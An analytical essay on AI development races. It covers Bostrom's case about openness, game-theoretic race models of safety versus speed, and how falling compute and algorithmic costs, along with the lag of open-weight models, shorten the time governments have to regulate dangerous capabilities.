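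Ben Goertzel, one of the OpenCog developers, answered the critics in *Transparent AGI* (2016). He granted that a particular finished system might be safer with a small, well-meaning group. But openness also affects what gets built, and he expected a varied community with no product to sell to notice risks that a company would overlook. He thought the value of secrecy depended partly on how AGI would work. There was a reasonable case for it if AGI needed one clever trick, but if it needed years of work on many components, departing employees would spread the secrets anyway. Leading models have developed more as he expected, through steady improvement by large teams. However, they need far more computing power than a volunteer community has, so the outsiders who gain most from published methods are often rival companies.

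### Bostrom's argument in steps

Bostrom made a more careful case than either of them. It goes roughly like this:

1. If developers share their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data.
2. More developers are then close to the front, and the leader's advantage shrinks.
3. Some safety work may be possible only when a system is almost finished. If it takes six months and the nearest rival is three months behind, a leader who does the work loses the lead.
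4. Some precautions may make a system worse at its job. A developer far ahead could put up with a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least for a while, but a developer slightly ahead could not.
5. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

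*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a race takes people as well as time away from safety research, because competitors want their best staff and their AI systems working on new abilities.

Openness also spreads control over AI. Bostrom saw the attraction of this, since a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI if many others can build it, but he doubted that it made the world safer overall. If attack turns out to be much easier than defence, for example because anyone can cheaply engineer a destructive microbe, a world with many independent powers is in serious danger. He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, since systems built from the same published code may all have the same flaw. Openness might not even prevent a small group from taking control. If hardware is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a few people could add that idea to everything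 others had published and build advanced AI first.

He gave openness more credit for bringing in outside critics. A developer can easily fool itself about safety because it gets less objective feedback about safety than about what its system can do. Outside critics should therefore improve safety work more than performance.

Different kinds of openness got different verdicts:

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
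|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Good | Everyone can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Science and code | Good in the near term, risky near the end | Closer competition leaves less room for caution |

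These verdicts depend partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly extend lives, even a short delay would mean that many people now alive die before they can benefit. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to favour openness if it speeds up progress. It plausibly does when one laboratory chooses to share, but a law that forced everyone to share might reduce investment. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care much more about whether humanity survives the transition to advanced AI than about whether it happens a few years earlier. On that view, Bostrom judged that losing the option to slow down was an important drawback of openness.

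The last row of the table suggests a compromise in which developers publish early and stop when the technology becomes dangerous. But Bostrom noted that a developer who can stop sharing has made no credible promise to share the benefits. OpenAI, for example, has since kept the weights of its leading models private.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about a narrow lead mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When µ is large, differences in capability affect which team wins much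 more than differences in safety do.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI works. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if

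*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than that.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and enmity is 1. The lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6 and the risk would be 40%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could take every precaution, however hostile the teams were.

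To get the average risk, weight each possible lead by how often it occurs. For two random capabilities, a lead of Δ has probability density 2(µ − Δ)/µ². Leads greater than *e* carry no risk, so if µ is at least as large as *e*,

risk = ∫₀^e (1 − Δ/*e*) × 2(µ − Δ)/µ² dΔ = *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²).

With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, this is 1/2 − 1/12 = 5/12, or about 42%.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two cases in which the teams know less. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. In a two-team race, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to 1, so only weak teams take risks. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, and the average risk for the same numbers is 1/3. With no information, a team doesn't even know its own capability. Reducing safety by a small amount ε improves its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing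 is worth *se*. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss at *s* = µ/(*en*), again up to 1. With the same numbers, two teams therefore take every precaution and the risk is zero.

The same formulas give the risk for larger races, still with *e* = 1 and µ = 2:

| Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
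|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger here because a leader who learns that a rival is close reduces safety to stay ahead. A leader who learns that it is far ahead can take more care, but with these numbers that happens too rarely to compensate. Extra teams raise the danger because they narrow the average gap between the best two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and capabilities are private. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

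In the model, a team that reveals how capable it is moves the race towards public information, which adds about eight percentage points to the risk of disaster in the two-team example. Sharing methods can be much worse because it makes the teams more alike in capability. If the lead falls to zero, the leader's safety level does too, and disaster is certain.

### Later models that disagree

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability

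*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 1, a lead of 0.3 wins about 57% of the time, and at *m* = 10 about 95%. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, and states mostly don't do it. Public information is then safer than private information, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. It becomes more dangerous only when small leads are decisive, which happens at about *m* = 6 in the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

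Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples also suggest that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have prevented much of the rush. But the very public launch of Sputnik made the United States speed up its own satellite programme. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases show that both effects can occur but not which is more common.

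Developers can also watch one another and respond, which the original model does not allow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. If the danger from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, all-out racing is not an equilibrium. In between, the firms may do either. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

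In the middle range, each firm holds back because it expects the other to start racing if it cheats. This works only if cheating is discovered quickly. When firms can hide new abilities until they deploy them, a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead, and beyond a certain delay firms stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find openness about capabilities helpful, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found it harmful. The later model seems closer to the present industry, in which the same few companies release models every few months and study one another's results. The earlier model may be a better guide to a final sprint that leaves no time to respond.

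Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches an even more favourable conclusion about sharing research. Laboratories in this model choose how much computing power to spend on new abilities. Going faster improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize and makes a catastrophe likelier for everyone. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

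*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of arriving early, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the figure is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

If every laboratory publishes every finding immediately, nobody can get ahead, so the second term disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so it has to count all the danger it creates instead of a third. The required reduction falls to *r*, or 0.25%. The dangerous period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, because the 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. At the slower pace, laboratories would also spend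 only 0.06% of their computing power on new abilities, which is hard to imagine any company doing.

The two models lead to different conclusions about sharing because they rest on different assumptions about what teams can still keep to themselves. In *Racing to the Precipice*, equally capable teams can still win by skipping precautions at the end, whereas in Gan's ideal case nobody can win. Actual releases are closer to the first situation. Gan acknowledges that releases come late, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what domestic laboratories publish. Most open-weight developers share a finished model but keep their training data or code private, so they can still get ahead with the next model.

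Other recent work mostly supports the concern about close competition. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar, and sharing methods would make them similar. They also find that firms sometimes wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In Gan's main case, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. This is a problem for any subsidy that adds competitors without changing what they compete for.

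However, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger lead is riskier than a narrow one when rivals are very hostile in the model that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe developed in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Bostrom's concern about small leads therefore applies best to rivals who dislike losing but could accept it.

### One winner, costly safety and no regulator

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that one team wins and only its precautions matter. This might be true of a system that took over the world, but not of models that help people break into hospital networks, since the third-best model can do that too. Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a race in which the loser's precautions also matter, and found it more dangerous because each side got less of the benefit of its own caution. But without a single winner, teams would also have less reason to race. In today's market, several companies make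 money at the same time, and customers can switch when a better model appears.

Safety work doesn't always slow developers down. One reader suggested in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* that developers would have to make AI safe in some respects for it to work well in the real world. That is right about ordinary reliability, since few businesses want an agent that deletes their files. It is less convincing about precautions that customers don't notice, such as protecting weights from theft or testing a model before internal use. Anthropic postponed its next training run for about two months to improve security, and two months is a large part of a three-month lead.

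Another reader proposed adding a government regulator. Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 1, and the law requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.5. The leader can then choose 0.8 and still win, so the risk falls from 70% to 20%, and the leader is safer than the law requires. But if only the leader obeys the law, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the risk rises to about 80%. The early opponents of regulation were right that a rule can make matters worse if a close competitor escapes it, but an enforceable rule can greatly reduce the risk even when the competitors are very close.

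### Trust, verification and the prize

Supporters of openness reply that it changes what developers want as well as what they know, a point Bostrom himself made. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of a rival's AI have less reason to put speed before safety. In the race model, sharing these benefits lowers enmity. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), so openness that halves the lead leaves safety unchanged if it also halves enmity. For example, safety is 0.3 with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, and it is still 0.3 with a lead of 0.15 and enmity of 0.5.

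Publishing code is unlikely to reduce enmity that much. A company whose rival uses its work to take its customers may well become more hostile. Bostrom suggested that developers own shares in one another, run joint research projects and pledge to collaborate, all of which would give them something to gain from a rival's success. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes another possibility, a bargain in which a leader shares some discoveries and a laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. The leader could stop sharing if the laggard broke the agreement, but it could not withhold discoveries it had already published. Goertzel was more optimistic about the effect of openness on governments, and warned that a closed military AGI could easily lead to an arms race.

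The argument about verification has better support. Fudenberg and Koh show why restraint requires rivals to see what each other is doing. However, rivals need to know about models that a company has not yet released, and publishing weights reveals a model only on the day of release. They could learn more from outside evaluators who report what a company is training without disclosing its methods. That would give competitors the foresight that Bostrom valued without helping them catch up with the leading developer.

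If Gan's model is roughly right, removing the prize would be the most effective change. But this would require every serious competitor to publish everything at the same time. If only one company did so, its rivals could use its research while keeping their own private.

### An experiment, and the behaviour of developers in 2025 and 2026

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play a simple racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

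The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict people's choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain. It was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. These results suggest that people copy what they see, so both caution and recklessness might spread when they are visible. However, every pair could see each other's moves, so the experiment does not show whether hiding them would have made the players safer.

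Real developers have raced without much openness. The leading companies are closed, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the idea, but they have not agreed on a common speed. The White House accord of the same month has no penalties and, as Gan points out, does not address pace. In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone would reduce risk only about 27% as much as a rule for everyone would.

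Open developers have a mixed record on safety. Moonshot accepted a lower score on its own hacking test when it filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a company that cared only about winning would not have done. But it had published Kimi K3 as planned after the British and American tests, and Z.ai published no results about GLM-5.2's safeguards. Closed companies have generally disclosed more about their tests. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of openness itself, because the main open developers are also behind, subject to different laws and short of computing power, and any of these might explain why they do less testing.

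Open competition seems to have shortened the lead, as Bostrom expected. The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the best closed ones on one index, although distillation may be partly why the gap is so small. A three-month lead is long enough for Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, and just about long enough for the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. It is too short for the six months of late safety work in Bostrom's example.

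Racing can also make developers less open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that it will promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. Physicists in several countries published important results on nuclear fission until about 1940, when American scientists began to conceal theirs as a bomb came to look feasible. AI companies have likewise become more secretive since 2017, when Bostrom described most leading ones as fairly open. Their secrecy is therefore partly a result of the race, and publishing more would not by itself remove the commercial and military rewards that started it.

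## How better hardware shortens the time for regulation

A narrow lead leaves less time for governments as well as for developers. The regulatory window is the time between the first warning of a dangerous capability and when people who might misuse it can get it. During that time a government can pass a rule, warn hospitals or pay for software repairs. Hibbard expected advancing technology to make regulation easier to evade. Cheaper chips do shorten the window, but better software shortens it more, and published weights can shorten it the most.

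### Four trends with one name

"Hardware progress" can mean any of four things, one of which is not hardware at all:

| Trend | What grows | Latest yearly rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Computation per dollar of chips | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Energy efficiency | Computation per unit of electricity | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Total stock | Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
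| Algorithmic efficiency | Ability per unit of training compute | Perhaps 10-fold | Perhaps 4 months |

Price-performance is the closest to Moore's law. Its growth of 49% a year since 2023, reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), lies between the two versions of the law that McGinnis could have used: doubling every 18 months, or 59% a year, and doubling every two years, or 41%. The estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, but growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over sales. Someone forecasting two years ahead therefore needs to know when the next generation will ship. The estimate also uses peak speeds and the price of the chip alone, so it leaves out the cost of servers and electricity.

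If a dollar buys 49% more computation each year, the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by 33% a year. This is close to the 30% decline that Gomes quotes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. The index also reports that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, which matters mainly to inspectors. A 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that Clymer's satellite program recognised, can run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents today. After two more years of such gains, it could run nearly twice as many.

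The stock of chips has grown much faster than either, because companies keep buying more of them. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. By January 2026 the chips Epoch had counted needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Growth in quarterly sales has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year, from about sixfold in 2023, and growth in the stock should slow towards the same rate because new chips are arriving less quickly relative to the total. The size of the stock limits how many copies of a model the world can run, and a large stock could let new software spread suddenly, which is known as hardware overhang. The worldwide total is a poor guide, however, to how much computing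 a small group can afford.

### How fast software improves

Algorithmic efficiency is a property of software, but improving it lowers the cost of training just as a cheaper chip does. Researchers measure it by picking a level of ability, finding models that reached it with progressively less training compute, and calculating how fast the compute requirement fell.

Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three, including one by Amodei, that cluster around a three- or fourfold improvement a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI,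 estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 60-fold a year, halving every two months. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of that estimate thought 60-fold was too high and threefold too low, and found 16- to 26-fold reasonable.

Catch-up is the right thing to measure because the people who worry regulators usually want to repeat what a leading company has already done. Unlike the leader, they can train on the answers of a model that already exists. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of its training compute.

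All these figures are uncertain. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so some trend lines are based on only a few data points, and Ho has seen the method produce an estimate of 30,000-fold improvement a year. Developers also tune their models to do well on public tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Most estimates leave out improvements in the later stages of training.

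Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data and from a few designs whose advantage grows with scale. In one experiment he describes, the transformer, a modern design, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds for much larger models, small projects gain less from published ideas than frontier laboratories do, and the high estimates exaggerate how quickly small projects can catch up.

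### Who gets a new capability first

When computing gets cheaper, small developers can do more, and so can the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate these consequences with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

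performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Better hardware has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model each year. The leading developers have the most money, so they reach each new level of performance first.

The access effect has been large. Training a program to recognise 93% of the pictures in a standard collection cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which implies that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Both rates reflect better software as well as cheaper chips.

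In the conference version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) describe how a capability spreads through three groups. Companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier discover it, firms with moderate budgets can train it some time later, and academics and individuals eventually can too. By then the leaders have developed something better, unless performance on the task has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer gain much of a lead.

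The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays the same, but the leaders' spending has risen quickly. Epoch AI finds that since 2020 the compute used to train frontier AI models has grown fivefold a year, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The leaders' advantage is therefore larger than the basic model implies.

Regulators therefore have only a few places to look for the first sign of danger. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require the largest investors in compute to warn them about dangerous capabilities, so that everyone else has time to prepare. This requirement would miss some cases. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and a similar specialised program might help someone design a weapon. Developers can also overlook what their own models can do. If outsiders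 find a dangerous ability after release, some may already be using it when the warning comes.

### How long before a small group can train its own

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs *C* today, that the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, and that a group has a budget of *B*. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*^*t*. The group can afford it when this equals *B*, which gives

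*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*).

A group with $1 million that wants a capability costing $100 million has to wait for the cost to fall by a factor of 100. This takes ln(100)/ln(*g*) years, where *g* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If hardware alone cuts the cost by 30% a year, *g* is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the wait is 12.9 years. If better algorithms also cut the cost threefold each year, *g* is 4.29 and the wait is 3.2 years.

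The table repeats the calculation with the current 49% rate for chips and a range of rates for software. Its last column subtracts two and a half years for a law to pass and take effect. That allows one year for Congress to pass the SAFE AI draft, which is optimistic, and the 18 months after passage before most of its measures would begin.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | *g* | Years until $1 million is enough | Years left after the law takes effect |
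|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| 2-fold | 2.98 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.47 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 14.9 | 1.7 | None (0.8 too late) |
| 50-fold | 74.5 | 1.1 | None (1.4 too late) |

Whether Congress could start after the warning and still finish in time depends mostly on a number that nobody knows well. At threefold, Congress would finish seven months early, and at tenfold, it would finish about ten months late.

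Chip prices matter less than discussions of hardware usually suggest. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the wait would lengthen only from 1.7 years to 2.0 if chips stopped getting cheaper. This estimate somewhat understates the role of hardware, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and some of the best algorithms help only at large scale. If companies could not keep increasing their computing power, algorithms might improve more slowly too.

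The wait depends heavily on the group's budget. With $10 million, the group would wait only half as long, about ten months at the tenfold rate, because ln(10) is half of ln(100). A hostile government or a large criminal business therefore waits much less time than a group of hobbyists.

The leaders' rising costs, by contrast, lengthen the time for regulation. If next year's most advanced capability costs 3.5 times as much to create as this year's, a group with $1 million must wait about five and a half months longer for it, counting from the date of its discovery. At the threefold rate, the extra wait is ten months. The time before groups that train their own models can afford the newest capabilities is therefore getting longer, even though every existing capability is getting cheaper.

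The formula has other weaknesses. *C* covers only the computing for a training run, but a real project also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs take talented engineers, and a group may not know the best methods if leading developers keep them private. However, distillation may let the group skip much of the work. I would be wary of any policy that relied on the result being accurate to within a year.

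### Once the weights are public

If a developer publishes weights with the dangerous capability after a delay of *d*, a group can download the model instead of training it, and needs only enough money to run it. For a group with that much money, the window is the shorter of *t* and *d*.

Recent tests suggest that the running cost is rarely an obstacle. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attacked several versions of the Firefox browser and succeeded against six, at roughly $1,000 each. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's newer simulated networks cost about $42 each. With a budget of $1 million, the formula gives a negative answer for either figure, so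 the group could already afford the attack.

The cost of running models is also falling. Gomes cites a 280-fold drop between November 2022 and October 2024 in the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, and Epoch AI's finding that prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much faster than FLOP per second, so chips contribute more to this fall than their arithmetic speed suggests. Gomes points out, however, that running somebody else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train one.

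Better hardware also makes it easier to run a model in private. The 35 H100s needed to hold Kimi K3 would have cost about $900,000 at Epoch's 2025 price of $26,000 each, not including servers and cooling. Renting them for a few days is far cheaper but leaves records with a cloud company. Cheaper chips with more memory would let more groups run the model without leaving those records.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

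The delay *d* is the time between a closed model reaching a capability first and an open model matching it. Several groups have tried to measure it.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the newer range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to sustain an attack through many steps, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it used fewer networks than tasks. AISI also did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

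Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, combined hacking tests into an index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than its estimate for the previous three years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

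| Ability | Who measured it | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Hacking | AISI | Models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Hacking | Lee and Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 |

These numbers don't show a steady trend towards parity. AISI's gap narrowed while Epoch's general gap widened a little, and both changes are small enough to depend on which models came out in which month.

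Epoch's estimate of the lag also depends on how it defines catching up. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch thinks even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed companies do not always release their best models. The extra lead from an unreleased model helps a regulator only if somebody reports the model.

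Another difficulty is that the gap between closed and open models can be measured only after an open model catches up. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to pass one threshold, and the open model DeepSeek R1 passed it 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models?* raises the question of whether to assign that gap to the date when the closed model appeared or the date when the open one caught up. A regulator who has just received a warning needs to know how long open models will take to catch up, which nobody can know yet. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In December, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out about five months after Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched.

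The same calculation applies to open developers, though they have far more money than the group with $1 million. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later. With *g* at 14.9, a developer with an eleventh of the money would be almost 11 months behind. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, caught up faster, which suggests that catch-up is quicker than Ho's central guess, that distillation helped, or that the compute estimates are wrong. The delay before open release therefore depends partly on how fast hardware and software improve, but also on what the open developer chooses to publish.

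Open release leaves a regulator four to seven months, compared with the about 20 months a $1 million group would need to train its own model at the tenfold rate. Congress could not pass and apply the SAFE AI draft in that time. A government can still use a few months to issue warnings and organise repairs, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. The government could gain more time by requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities when internal use begins, since the measured lag starts only when the closed model is released.

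### When a capability reaches a home computer

The largest open models still need a small data centre's worth of equipment. Someone who wants to run a model on one ordinary machine has to wait longer.

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with open ones that would fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The small models trailed by an average of 6.3 months on a combined index of intelligence, about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in users' votes on Arena. Epoch credited distillation, steady growth in the training of open models, and better graphics cards.

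Memory limits the size of the model a graphics card can run. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for a model with about 40 billion parameters. Compressed to about 0.54 bytes per parameter, such a model takes up 22 gigabytes, and other software and the working memory for a short conversation take another nine. Even at that compression, Kimi K3 would fill about 1.5 terabytes, the memory of 47 such cards.

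The six-to-twelve-month figure probably understates how far home computers lag behind the frontier. It is more than a year old, and small models are more likely than large ones to be tuned to particular tests. Epoch also assumed short conversations, whereas a model that reasons at length or works through a long attack needs more memory. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), who works on running AI on personal hardware, expects a card like the RTX 5090 to match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already several months behind the best closed models, so on his forecast the total delay would be nearly two years. That is one practitioner's guess, but it makes sense that home computers would handle long agent tasks later than exam questions.

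A delay of a year or two between an AI system needing a data centre and needing only a gaming computer would be useful, because cloud companies and sellers of large machines could check their customers in the meantime. It would not protect against groups that can afford to rent 35 good chips.

### Whether the leaders can buy enough defence

The leaders can spend their money on protection as well as on new abilities. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a company with a better model could find and repair weaknesses in software before someone uses a weaker model to exploit them. Even if the two models were equally good, the leader could run many more copies, or run them faster.

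The leading closed developers have far more resources than open ones. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. Its models keep improving while open ones catch up. AISI measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leaders would move on to tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long over a lag of four to seven months.

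This advantage is real, but defenders also have to get repairs to users quickly. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from repairs that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, rather than discovering the weaknesses itself. A frontier model may be necessary to find a subtle flaw, but a model six months behind can exploit it once the repair reveals its location. Faster discovery by defenders can therefore give attackers more flaws to exploit, unless updates reach users almost as soon as the repairs become public.

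Lambert reconsidered his relatively relaxed view of open models after a wave of serious software flaws in October 2026 that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) guessed that defenders had brought in more people and money behind the scenes. He took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, and expected the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. His reading of those few bad weeks is fair, but emergency teams would also be overstretched if defenders were losing.

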